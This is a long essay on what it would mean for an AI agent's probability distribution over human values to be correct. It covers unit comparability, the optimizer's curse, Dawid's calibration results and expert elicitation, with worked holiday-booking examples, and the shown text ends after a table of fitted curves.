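# What It Would Mean for a Prior over Human Values to Be Correct

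## Probabilities over what people value

A value prior is a set of probabilities over rival accounts of what people want. The idea comes from decision theory. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it because a machine that acts on people's behalf needs a goal, and nobody can write down a complete and accurate description of what people value. If a designer settles on one description and the machine optimizes hard for it, the machine will tend towards actions that the description overrates. Researchers call the loss of value from optimizing an imperfect stand-in a Goodhart failure, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

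One proposed remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people value. It assigns a probability to each of many descriptions of human values, then takes the action with the best average score, weighted by those probabilities. People handle uncertainty about the weather in much the same way. We can check a forecaster's probabilities against a record of wet and dry days, but we have no comparable record of how often each description of human values has turned out true. So it is far from obvious what would make one set of starting probabilities correct and another mistaken.

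### The parts of the model

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The sizes of the differences between the numbers also matter. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between having B for certain and tossing a fair coin for A or C. Then the utility of B is exactly halfway between those of A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

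A *value hypothesis* is one such function, treated as a possible account of what people value. The hypotheses are u₁, u₂ and so on, and uᵢ(a) is the worth of action a if hypothesis i is true. If the action's results are uncertain, uᵢ(a) is its average worth over those results. The *value prior* gives each hypothesis a probability pᵢ before any evidence comes in, and these probabilities add up to one. The *support* of the prior is the set of hypotheses with a probability above zero.

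Nobody can observe values directly, so an agent has to infer them from what people do. This requires a *choice model*, an assumption about how probable each choice would be under each value hypothesis. A single lapse refutes every hypothesis on which it was a bad choice if the model gives mistakes zero probability, but is only weak evidence against them if the model allows for mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior* probability of each hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the observed behaviour under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero whatever people do.

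To decide, the agent computes for every available action

EU(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(a)

and takes the action with the highest total, using posterior probabilities in place of the pᵢ once it has seen evidence. The weighted sum on the right is the *mixture*. It is itself a utility function, one more assignment of numbers to actions, and the agent pursues it as single-mindedly as it would pursue any other.

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) points out that a weight in a mixture sets the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis off against another, and doesn't guarantee any hypothesis a share of the resources. In an example from the discussion beneath the essay, an agent thinks it equally likely that only paperclips matter and that only staples do. It has no reason to make half of each. It might make a hybrid object that scored well on both counts, but if the hybrid is bulkier than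 either original, the agent does better to fill the world with whichever of the two takes fewer resources to produce and ignore the other hypothesis.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose a software assistant has to book a holiday for a traveller it doesn't know well. It can book a mountain trek (action A) or a week by a lake (action B). Hypothesis 1 is that she cares most about novelty, and hypothesis 2 is that she cares most about rest.

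| | Trek (A) | Lake (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hypothesis 2 with its scale doubled | 0 | 12 |

With the last row set aside for now, suppose hypothesis 1 has probability p. The trek then has an expected utility of 10p, and the lake has 6 whatever p is. The assistant books the trek only if p is above 0.6, which is odds of better than 3 to 2 on hypothesis 1.

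The assistant uses its choice model to update on evidence. Suppose it sees the traveller pass over a familiar restaurant for a new one, which its choice model makes 80% likely under hypothesis 1 and 40% likely under hypothesis 2. The observation doubles the odds on hypothesis 1. An assistant that started at even odds moves to 2:1, a posterior of about 0.67, and books the trek. Another assistant, with the same choice model and the same observation, started with a prior of 0.4. Its odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a posterior of about 0.57, and it books the lake. Only their priors differ. More evidence of the same kind would eventually lead the second assistant to choose the trek too, but it has to book the holiday using the evidence it has.

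The last row of the table doubles every number under hypothesis 2. This changes nothing about the traveller, because somebody who cares about rest in the way hypothesis 2 describes would still rank every holiday, and every gamble between holidays, exactly as before. But the lake's expected utility is now 6p + 12(1 − p), and the trek beats it only if p is above 0.75. The required odds have doubled with the scale, from 3:2 to 3:1. The assistant that reached a posterior of 0.67 and booked the trek would book the lake after this change of units.

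The rule behind both thresholds is short. The agent prefers A when

p₁ / p₂ > [u₂(B) − u₂(A)] / [u₁(A) − u₁(B)]

so that the odds on hypothesis 1 must exceed the ratio of what is at stake under hypothesis 2 to what is at stake under hypothesis 1. Adding a constant to all of a hypothesis's numbers does no harm, since the constant drops out of the differences. Multiplying them does. And because only the product of a probability and a scale enters the decision, an agent with odds of 3 to 1 and the doubled scale acts just like an agent with odds of 3 to 2 and the original one. Two designers might agree entirely on how likely each hypothesis is, write the hypotheses down in different units, and build machines that act differently.

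A probability such as 0.6 may therefore be a good report of how likely a hypothesis is, without any mention of units. But as a weight in the mixture, it is neither correct nor incorrect until someone puts the hypotheses on a common scale. General claims about how much weight is enough also depend on that scale. Demski suggests, as a rough first analysis, that the true utility function needs a weight above one half to ensure that the agent gives it any consideration, because with less than that the other hypotheses together can outweigh it. This is right if the utilities under every hypothesis span the same range, say from 0 to 1. If the true function's range is instead 0 to 3 and the others' ranges stay the same, a weight above one quarter is enough.

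### Finding a common scale

Philosophers met this difficulty in their work on moral uncertainty, the question of how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is true. Their formalism is nearly the same, with moral theories in place of value hypotheses and "choiceworthiness" in place of utility. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness as a default for cases that meet two conditions. Each theory must fix the ratios of differences in choiceworthiness between options, as a utility function does for utility. The theories must also be *unit-comparable*, meaning that the gap between two options on one theory can be expressed as a multiple of the gap between two options on another.

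The argument against unit-comparability is the holiday example in general form. If a theory is nothing more than a ranking of gambles, then its numbers are fixed only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, and no fact remains that could make one theory's unit larger or smaller than another's. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, likens the attempt to average across theories without such a fact to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. (Carr nevertheless calls this the easy problem. The hard one concerns theories that only rank options and have no meaningful differences at all.)

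The factor of two in the example is also mild. MacAskill and colleagues report a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which an agent is unsure whether total or average happiness matters. The agent can raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion, but doing so would halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness, the agent should go ahead unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters. That is a threshold of about twelve billion to one, and nearly all of it comes from the choice of unit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such a lopsided result doesn't prove the common scale wrong, because nobody draws that kind of conclusion when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That possibility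 dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to count the destruction of the planet as less bad.

Several proposals exist for supplying the missing unit. Ted Lockhart's is to rescale each theory so that the best and worst available options are equally far apart on all of them. In the holiday example, this would make the gap between trek and lake the same size under both hypotheses, and the threshold would fall to 0.5. Awkwardly, though, the threshold can then depend on an option that no sensible assistant would book. If a third holiday is added that is worth 0 under both hypotheses, the range under hypothesis 1 runs from 0 to 10, and the gap between trek and lake covers only four tenths of it. Under hypothesis 2 the gap still covers the whole range, so the threshold rises to about 0.71.

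MacAskill and colleagues raise another objection to all methods that use only the shape of the numbers. They compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts each animal at half the value of a human. Both theories assign a value of 100 to a world of 100 humans. If the options also include a world with those humans and 800 animals, the second theory assigns that world 500, and equalizing the ranges reduces the value it assigns to the 100 humans to 20. The method therefore creates a difference in how the two theories value humans where there was none before.

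Jacob Ross and Christian Tarsney instead start from what the theories have in common. If two theories agree about how bad some pain is, or about how much pleasure counts, that agreement can set the unit for comparing them. This seems natural for value hypotheses, because many of them will share most of their content. But it doesn't help when hypotheses share nothing, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that different points of agreement can yield inconsistent units for the same pair of theories.

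Their own answer is that degrees of choiceworthiness are real magnitudes, as masses are on one view of physics. A theory and its doubled copy are then two distinct theories, and the puzzle about units becomes a question of how to divide credence (degree of belief) among the copies. In the traveller's case, the support would include both versions of hypothesis 2. If they share its probability equally, the effective scale is 1.5 times the original and the threshold for the trek is about 0.69.

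The manoeuvre creates a problem for a machine that learns from behaviour. The two copies rank all gambles the same way, so if the choice model depends only on that ranking, none of the traveller's choices will favour one copy over the other. The prior alone will permanently determine their relative weight. With a choice model in which people err less often when more is at stake, the machine could distinguish the copies, but only by using people's error rates to measure utility, which is another way of choosing a unit.

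Carr has also proposed doing without theories. The agent instead spreads its credence directly over how choiceworthy an option might really be, whichever theory is true, and averages over those possibilities. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, replies that comparisons of value still need justifying, since that need was never peculiar to theories, though he thinks the method can be used. He seems right about the justification at least, because the assistant still has to decide whether a restful traveller's loss on the trek is 6 or 12. Carr's survey concludes that each solution faces objections, some of them serious, but that there are enough plausible candidates to expect one to work. A designer who writes down a value prior must either pick one of these solutions or choose a unit without noticing.

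### Where the question came from

The debate about correct value priors began as a debate about Goodhart failures. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had argued that an agent can avoid these failures if it represents its uncertainty about the goal rather than assuming a particular one. Demski quotes him as saying that if we account properly for our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Demski had earlier made a similar but narrower claim about what he calls regressional Goodhart, the disappointment that follows when one picks the option with the highest estimate, because that estimate is likely to be too high. He withdrew that claim in 2019.

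Demski opens with an argument he describes as a loose intuition. Each candidate utility function is only partly right, which makes it dangerous to optimize. A weighted sum of these functions is also only partly right. It may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization before it breaks down, but Demski sees this as only a difference of degree. Averaging also doesn't reliably make the agent cautious. The agent will still do something that is terrible according to one hypothesis if it is moderately good according to many others.

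Defenders of averaging respond that once we have put our uncertainty into a probability distribution, maximizing expected value is the best policy by our own standards. The question about correctness comes from Demski's reply. He asks what the distribution has to be for this defense to hold, and finds two possibilities.

On one reading of correctness, the true utility function is in some objective sense drawn from the distribution, as if from an urn that contains each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. The distribution must also cover everything that could count as evidence. Demski grants that in this case maximizing the expectation is objectively the best strategy, and that every kind of Goodhart failure disappears, because the agent has already modelled the extreme and deceptive cases correctly. He thinks the condition is unrealistic, because an agent is a small part of a world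 far more complicated than any distribution it can hold and compute with. MacAskill and colleagues also observe that there are no objective chances about which moral theory is true, apart from 0 and 1. Their point doesn't carry over directly to what people value, which is a contingent matter. If an agent serves one person picked from a large population, that person's values are almost literally a draw from an urn. But for the values of humanity as a whole, it is hard to say what the other draws would have been.

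The other possibility is that the distribution records somebody's precise beliefs. Demski accepts that this would also justify the argument, since someone with those beliefs should maximize the expectation. But the designer of a working machine chooses its prior partly because it is easy to write down and compute with, and it will not match anyone's precise beliefs about human values, if anyone has such beliefs. Defenders of averaging can then only hope that the prior is "good enough", and they must explain what it is good enough for.

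Four years later, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for short research projects, set out to study soft optimization, a family of methods that stop short of taking the highest-scoring action. The *AISC team report* (2023) describes how this work led them back to the problem of the prior. In their model, the agent sees a noisy estimate of the true utility function rather than human choices, so a model of the noise replaces the choice model in the traveller example. The team distinguish an ideal distribution of beliefs from the one an agent actually estimates. Maximizing expected utility is optimal with the ideal distribution, but with the estimated one the agent is again maximizing a stand-in for the right objective, and the Goodhart problem returns one level up. Adding a distribution over the possible errors of the first only moves the problem up another level.

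The team define the ideal distribution as the result of Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior that includes all available knowledge, explicit and implicit. This leaves open what makes a prior well-specified. Their best guess is that a correct prior has to contain everything the designer knows about where the estimate might differ from the true value, with rules such as a prohibition on killing as an extreme case. But they write that they are confused about exactly what such a prior must satisfy, and about in what sense the true values are a sample from it. They argue that this gap matters in practice because the agent relies on its prior in two situations. A deployed agent may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values, and the best-looking actions tend to lie far from the cases on which designers have data.

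This history raises two separate questions, what makes the weights right and whether the support contains the truth. On the sampling account, the weights are right because of a fact about the world, and on the belief account, because of somebody's state of mind. People who accept the belief account can still disagree about whose mind matters and in what condition; MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their own rule should use the credences a person has or those the person ought to have. The assumption that the support contains the truth is the *closed-world assumption*, which statisticians and agent theorists also call realizability, and no adjustment of the weights can make it true. A designer who reports her beliefs honestly may still leave out the correct hypothesis because she never thought of it, or include it with a weight so small that it never affects what the machine does.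 Demski doubts that there is always a correct hypothesis to include, since people may have no utility function that captures their preferences exactly.

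## What a correct prior would guarantee

If an agent has the correct prior, its chosen action is worth, on average, what the agent estimated, even though the agent chose that action for its high estimate. No other way of choosing from the same evidence does better on average. The proof is short, but both guarantees are averages over a distribution, and most of the difficulty is in saying which distribution to use.

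### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose an agent uses no prior. It measures what each action is worth and takes the one with the highest measurement. Suppose also that the measurements are unbiased, so the errors average zero whatever an action is really worth. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the agent should still expect the action it chooses to be worth less than it measured.

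In their simplest case there are three options, all worth exactly 0, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest measurement still gets 0, which is on average 0.85 less than she expected. With four options the average shortfall is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54.

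In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short general proof. It compares the favourite, which is the option with the highest measurement, with the winner, which is the option with the highest true value. The favourite's measurement is at least as high as the winner's, and its true value is at most as high. So the favourite's overestimate, its measurement minus its true value, is at least as large as the winner's. The winner's overestimate averages zero, because the measurements don't affect which option is the winner. The favourite's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

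The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best option then has the highest measurement more often. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) attributes to an error in their simulation.) The shortfall is also smaller when errors are shared than when they are independent, because an error that raises every measurement equally favours no option over another.

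Researchers still overlook the effect. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions published in *Management Science* over the past decade. All but two evaluated a policy's benefits with a method subject to this optimism.

### Why a correct prior removes the disappointment

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each measurement with a prior over the true values and to choose by the resulting posterior averages. Write e for the evidence and U(a) for the true worth of action a, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's estimate of a is

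m(a, e) = E[U(a) | e]

which is the average of U(a) over the posterior. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, a\*(e). This choice depends on the evidence and on nothing else, so once we fix the evidence, a\*(e) is simply one particular action, and its estimate is as accurate on average as that of any other action:

E[U(a\*(e)) | e] = m(a\*(e), e)

Averaging both sides over all the evidence that might have come in gives

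E[U(a\*)] = E[m(a\*, e)]

The left side is the chosen action's average worth, and the right side is the agent's average estimate. The *AISC team report* derives the same equality. The second half of the guarantee holds because any other rule would, given the same evidence, pick some action b whose true worth averages m(b, e), which can't exceed the highest estimate.

The unbiased measurements had no such protection because their errors average out for a fixed true value, and the agent doesn't know the true values when it chooses. It knows only the measurements. A posterior average is right on average across all the true values that could have produced a given measurement, so choosing by the measurement can't introduce a bias. Smith and Winkler describe this difference as a matter of "proper conditioning".

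To illustrate the guarantee, suppose the holiday assistant serves many travellers and starts with even odds that each one values novelty. Before booking, it sees the traveller make one restaurant choice. As before, its choice model says that travellers who value novelty choose the new restaurant 80% of the time and other travellers choose it 40% of the time. If a traveller chooses the new restaurant, the assistant again books the trek, which it estimates is worth 6.67. If she chooses the familiar one, its probability that she values novelty falls to one quarter, and it books the lake, which is worth 6.

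| Travellers served | Average estimate of the booking | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| Half novelty, half rest | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Novelty-lovers only | 6.53 | 9.20 |
| Rest-lovers only | 6.27 | 3.60 |
| One fifth novelty, four fifths rest | 6.32 | 4.72 |

When the mix of travellers matches the prior, estimate and outcome agree exactly across the whole population, but not within either group. Rest-lovers get 3.6 on average from bookings that the assistant estimated at 6.27, and novelty-lovers get enough above the estimate to make up the difference. The guarantee therefore holds for a population, or across a range of possibilities, but not for any particular person. That is a serious limitation if the agent has only one set of values to serve, such as those of humanity as a whole.

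In the bottom row of the table, the prior is wrong. The average holiday is worth 1.6 less than the assistant estimates, and the assistant would do better to ignore travellers' restaurant choices and send everyone to the lake, which is worth 6 to both groups. An assistant that knew the true mix would do this, because even after seeing a traveller choose the new restaurant, it would give novelty a probability of only one third.

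The choice model also has to be right. If rest-lovers actually try new restaurants as often as novelty-lovers do, the average holiday is worth 5.2, not the estimated 6.53, even when the population is evenly split.

### An agent with the wrong variance

A wrong prior can do harm even when every later calculation is faultless. Suppose that the true values of actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that measurement errors are also normal. The posterior average is then the measurement multiplied by

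prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

so that the agent pulls each measurement towards 0, and pulls hardest on the least reliable ones. Action A has a measured value of 3 with an error variance of 1. Action B has a measured value of 5 with an error variance of 9.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 3 | 5 |
| Error variance | 1 | 9 |
| Estimate with the correct prior variance of 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
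| Estimate with a prior variance of 100 | 2.97 | 4.59 |

An agent that assumes a variance of 100 hardly adjusts the measurements, so it picks B and expects a value of 4.59. Over many cases with these same two measurements, B is worth 0.5 on average and A is worth 1.5. The agent therefore loses an average of 1.0 by choosing B over A, and B falls an average of 4.09 short of its expectation. The loss from choosing B depends on the two measurements differing in reliability. If their error variances were equal, the agent would shrink both measurements by the same fraction and rank B first whatever variance it assumed.

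A wrong prior can lead to disappointment without leading to a worse choice. Any assumed variance below 11 leads to the right choice between A and B, so a prior that is wrong by a factor of ten may do no harm here. An agent that assumes a variance of 4 correctly picks A, though it expects 2.4 instead of 1.5. But if there were a third action known to be worth exactly 2, the overestimate would make the agent wrongly pass it over. A similar case comes up in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where an agent deciding whether to pay for continued access to a group of options will pay too much if it overrates them all.

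The broader prior fails in this example, even though people who worry that a prior is overconfident often recommend a broader one. A variance of 100 looks modest because it rules out so little, but it implies that actions worth 10 more or less than average are common, so an agent with this prior finds nothing suspicious in a measurement of 5. Senn (2012) observes in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that priors which are vague about a quantity are "infinitely informative about themselves". He writes that one would need dozens and perhaps thousands of true effects to learn from data what such a prior implies about the effects of drugs. A narrow prior is no safer, because an agent that assumed a variance of 1 would pick A and lose 1.62 if the true variance were 100.

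An agent that is certain the true values have a variance of 100 can't correct this belief by measuring more actions, because it treats each action as a separate draw from a distribution it already knows. It can't use even clear evidence that the belief is wrong. If it measures many actions with an error variance of 1, the measurements will have a variance of about 101 if the belief is right, but only about 2 if the true values have a variance of 1. Senn discusses the same rigidity in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013). In this paradox, described by the statistician Philip Dawid, a Bayesian's conclusions about a treatment stay the same whether or not somebody singled it out for its extreme results. Senn explains that with ten treatments and a standard fixed prior, no information can pass from one treatment to another.

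He suggests putting a second prior over the possible forms of the first, so that the agent can learn about the spread of true values from all the treatments together. This helps, but the agent needs a source for the second prior too. Senn's earlier article, *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's* (2008), found in this analysis "a disturbing dependence of inference on prior specification". The agent must also know the size of its measurement errors, which an agent that learns values from behaviour has to get from the choice model.

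Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get these distributions, and explores a method that doesn't need them. The agent sets the lowest value it would accept, then picks the action whose measurement could be wrong by the most standard deviations before the action's true value fell below that minimum. With a minimum of 0, A's measurement has 3 standard deviations to spare and B's has about 1.7, so the agent picks A. With a minimum of 2.5, A's has 0.5 to spare and B's has about 0.8, so it picks B. This removes the prior, but the agent's choice now depends on the minimum, which someone has to decide.

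### Which distribution the average refers to

The proof of the guarantee used only the rules for averages and conditional probabilities, not facts about how people's values are actually distributed. It therefore works for any distribution, as long as the agent uses the same distribution both to update and to choose.

The loss of 1.0 for the agent with the variance of 100 is an average over true values with a variance of 1. If we average over the agent's own prior instead, B is worth 4.59 on average, the choice is optimal, and the expected disappointment is zero. Similarly, the holiday assistant that believes in an even split but serves mostly rest-lovers chooses optimally when we average over its own prior.

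Consistency, which statisticians call *coherence*, is a weak requirement. A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, or equivalently if nobody could use them to sell her a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Joseph Kadane, commenting on a paper by Dawid, gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects her forecasts to do very well.

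A designer can't defend a prior by pointing out that the agent expects good results from it, because the agent would expect good results from any prior it had.

### Dawid's calibration theorem

A natural reply is that an agent with a bad prior would eventually discover this from experience. Dawid examined this possibility in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), using the example of a weather forecaster. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, having seen how all his earlier forecasts turned out. He is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which he said 30%, and likewise for every other figure.

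Dawid proved a more general result, which applies to any set of test days as long as the decision to include a day depends only on what the forecaster knew when he made that day's forecast. (Without this condition, one could include only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad.) If the set grows without limit, the forecaster must give probability one to the claim that the difference between the proportion of rainy days in the set and his average forecast over the set shrinks to zero.

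If we count a rainy day as 1 and a dry day as 0, then by the forecaster's own probabilities the outcome minus the forecast averages zero on each day, whatever happened before. So in his view these differences can build up in one direction only by chance, and over a long enough run they average out. Again, the proof doesn't use any facts about how the weather actually behaves.

Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. An onlooker would say that he guesses too low. But each forecast already takes the record into account, so by his own probabilities the outcomes are like independent tosses of a fair coin, and the record is an extraordinary run of luck. If he raises his next forecast to correct for it, he departs from his original probabilities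 and is no longer coherent. Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster should be so sure of himself, and that miscalibration is a real possibility that nobody should give a probability of zero.

Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and replace when its predictions go wrong. He admitted that this isn't coherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Kadane replied that a complete set of prior probabilities already specifies a response to every possible record, and that no finite record proves anything about the long run, so the forecaster has no reason to change his mind halfway. This seems right about the ideal forecaster. But Kadane also stressed that no human could write down such a complete set, and a designer who has written down something much cruder has good reason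 to take Dawid's advice.

Suppose that some process generates the weather, that the forecaster considers this process among others, and that his prior gives some weight to every process he considers. The theorem then implies that, under mild technical conditions, his forecasts will in fact become calibrated. This result depends on the closed-world assumption that the true process is among those he considers, which is a claim about the world and may be false.

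Without such a claim, every prior is miscalibrated on some possible pattern of weather, as Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). In his construction, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. After a forecast of 30%, the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70%, it is 30%. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot proved that such failures are the rule in one mathematical sense. This sense can be described as a game in which two players take turns extending an endless record of snowy and snowless days. One player wants to spoil the forecaster's calibration, and she can always succeed, whatever the other player writes. She records snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and no snow otherwise, until the error is large.

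To dismiss weather of this kind as extremely unlikely, we need a distribution over sequences of weather that we have reason to trust. Belot reports that Dawid responded to an earlier result by Mark Schervish by arguing that the sequences that defeat every computable forecaster must be rare, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them probability zero. But this again uses forecasters' own priors to justify trusting them. Belot's way of counting avoids this circularity, but it counts equally against every prior, so it can't help anyone choose between a good one and a bad one.

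An agent that is uncertain about values is in a weaker position than the forecaster, since it may never learn how good its choices were. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, considered people who assess probabilities without hearing the outcomes. If the order of a set of events makes no difference to such a person's probabilities, she expects to be well calibrated on the set only if she also regards the events as independent. Judgements about one person's values are not independent. If the holiday assistant books a hundred treks for the same traveller at a posterior of two thirds, and never hears whether the traveller enjoyed them, it estimates each trek's worth at 6.67 but knows that the average will be either 10 or 0. Each estimate still equals the trek's expected worth under the assistant's own posterior, but the assistant no longer has any assurance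 that its errors will cancel out over time.

Some subjectivists reject judging probabilities by long-run frequencies. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that frequencies are irrelevant to whether the probability of any particular event is a good one, and defines calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion. Every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated under this definition. The definition is consistent, but it gives the designer of a value prior no goal beyond coherence.

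### Who could have predicted the disappointment

Demski argues that a Bayesian agent can't predict its own disappointment, because if it could, it would already have lowered its estimate, but somebody else may be able to predict it. Demski therefore asks for a further property, that no rule for raising or lowering the agent's estimates according to their size should systematically improve them. In an example from the discussion of his essay, options that an agent scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A learner that tracked its errors would notice the pattern and lower its estimates for such options, even if none of its hypotheses explained the overestimates. The options it ranked highest might then have scores of about 0.989.

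This kind of correction needs a record of how earlier choices turned out. Demski notes that even with a record, it helps little with extreme options of a kind the agent has rarely encountered, and a powerful optimizer tends to seek those out.

The onlooker's prediction also depends on a prior. An onlooker who believes that true values have a variance of 1 will predict that the agent in our example will be disappointed with B, while one who believes the variance is 10,000 will predict a pleasant surprise, since her own estimate of B is almost 5. Almost any prior looks foolish from some other prior, so an onlooker's disagreement isn't enough to show that the agent is wrong. We also need a reason to side with one onlooker over the other.

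To make this explicit, let P be the agent's prior and Q the distribution we use to judge it, and write a_P and a_Q for the actions that agents with these priors would choose. The cost of using P is

E_Q[U(a_Q)] − E_Q[U(a_P)]

This loss is never negative, and in the variance example it is 1.0 once we fix the two measurements. If we judge P by itself, so that Q is P, the loss is zero by definition. The guarantee is therefore informative only if something other than the agent's use of Q justifies Q as the standard.

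A standard for priors has to allow that uncertainty can be the right response to limited evidence. The most obvious standard, on which Q gives probability one to the correct value hypothesis, is independent of the agent but makes every uncertain prior incorrect. By that standard, the holiday assistant's even odds would be a mistake about every traveller it met, even in a population that was half novelty-lovers and half rest-lovers.

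Facts about human psychology could supply such a standard, at least for an agent that serves someone picked at random from a population. Q could instead be the credences of the person who builds the machine. She has these whether or not she writes them into the machine, so its prior can be wrong by this standard even if her beliefs are inaccurate.

Another possibility is what a human would believe after learning and thinking much more than anyone has. Smith and Winkler similarly define the "true value" of an option as the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. In a footnote, they report an objection that this value is still subjective because it depends on what the decision maker knows.

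The claim that the agent won't disappoint means something different for each choice of Q. If Q is a frequency, the claim is a prediction about a population and could turn out to be false. If Q is the designer's credences, it means only that she expects no disappointment, and a colleague with different credences may reasonably expect some. If Q is the belief of an ideally informed human, nobody alive can tell whether the agent meets the standard.

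## The designer's own credences as the standard

The most direct standard for a value prior is the beliefs of the designer who chooses its numbers. By this standard, the prior is correct if every pᵢ equals her credence in hypothesis i. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that a traveller wants novelty. The correct value for that hypothesis is then 0.6, not 0.4, even if only one traveller in five turns out to want novelty.

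### What coherence demands

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the theory behind this standard between the 1920s and the 1950s. They treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which shows in the risks she will take. Her credence in rain is 0.6 if she regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. On the strictest version of their view, coherence is the only demand on credences. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.6 in both hypothesis 1 and hypothesis 2, which can't both be true. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each for 60 cents, and she will have paid $1.20 to get back at most a dollar. She would be coherent if she lowered the second credence to 0.4, and just as coherent if she changed the pair to 0.99 and 0.01.

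Savage also showed that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects meet certain conditions, she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility with one set of probabilities and one utility function. To the designer, this result justifies the machine. Suppose her credence in novelty is 0.7, she copies it faithfully into the machine, and she wants the traveller to have whatever the traveller values. She expects 7 from the trek and 6 from the lake, so she wants the machine to book the trek, and it does. A colleague whose credence is 0.5 expects only 5 from the trek and thinks the machine's choice loses 1 in expectation. By the subjectivist standard, neither the designer nor the colleague has made a mistake, even though the traveller knows she wants a rest and gets 0 from the trek.

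Even the designer's own justification needs an extra premise. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that axiomatic arguments for maximizing expected utility assume a utility function derived from the agent's own preferences, including preferences among arbitrary lotteries. He sees no good reason to think people have such preferences if we put no limits on what they may care about. Here the preferences are the designer's, not the traveller's. The argument supports maximizing the mixture only if she has already settled how a restful traveller's loss compares with an adventurous traveller's, which is the problem of the common scale again.

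### Getting the beliefs onto paper

Statisticians call turning a person's beliefs into a probability distribution *elicitation*. Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005) describe it as a key task for subjectivist Bayesians, though they note that sceptics think it cannot, or perhaps should not, be done. The classic procedure needs an expert who has the knowledge, a modeller who will use the distribution, and a statistician who trains the expert and gives feedback. The designer of a value prior will usually be both expert and modeller, an overlap that *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) notes is possible.

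*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, describes how five experts spent a day estimating how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in Britain would have in 2035. They used the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley. SHELF starts with a definition of the quantity that everyone interprets the same way. For the holiday assistant, "how much travellers value novelty" would fail at this step. "The share of next year's customers who would pick the trek if both holidays cost the same" might pass, but it describes choices, and the designer would need her choice model to infer what people value.

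The expert next writes down the lowest and highest figures she finds plausible. To test them, she imagines a report that the true figure lies just outside this range. If she would believe the report, the range is too narrow. She then names a median, which she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above as below, and quartiles, which divide each side of the median into two equally likely parts. The facilitator suggests no numbers, because people's estimates drift towards any number they have just seen. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people who attended his courses. He asked them how likely it was that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and how likely it was that more than 2 million did. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both.

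After this the statistician has perhaps five numbers and needs a whole probability curve. Oakley, in *Expert elicitation*, counts this among the main challenges of the field. Suppose our designer is estimating how much better a new kind of holiday is than the lake, in units of utility, and gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −1 and 1. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows three standard curves as possible fits to one expert's judgements, and all three can match our designer's answers exactly.

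| Curve | Upper third begins at | Chance of a value beyond ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 1 in 65 billion |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.63 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Cauchy | 0.58 | 1 in 16 |

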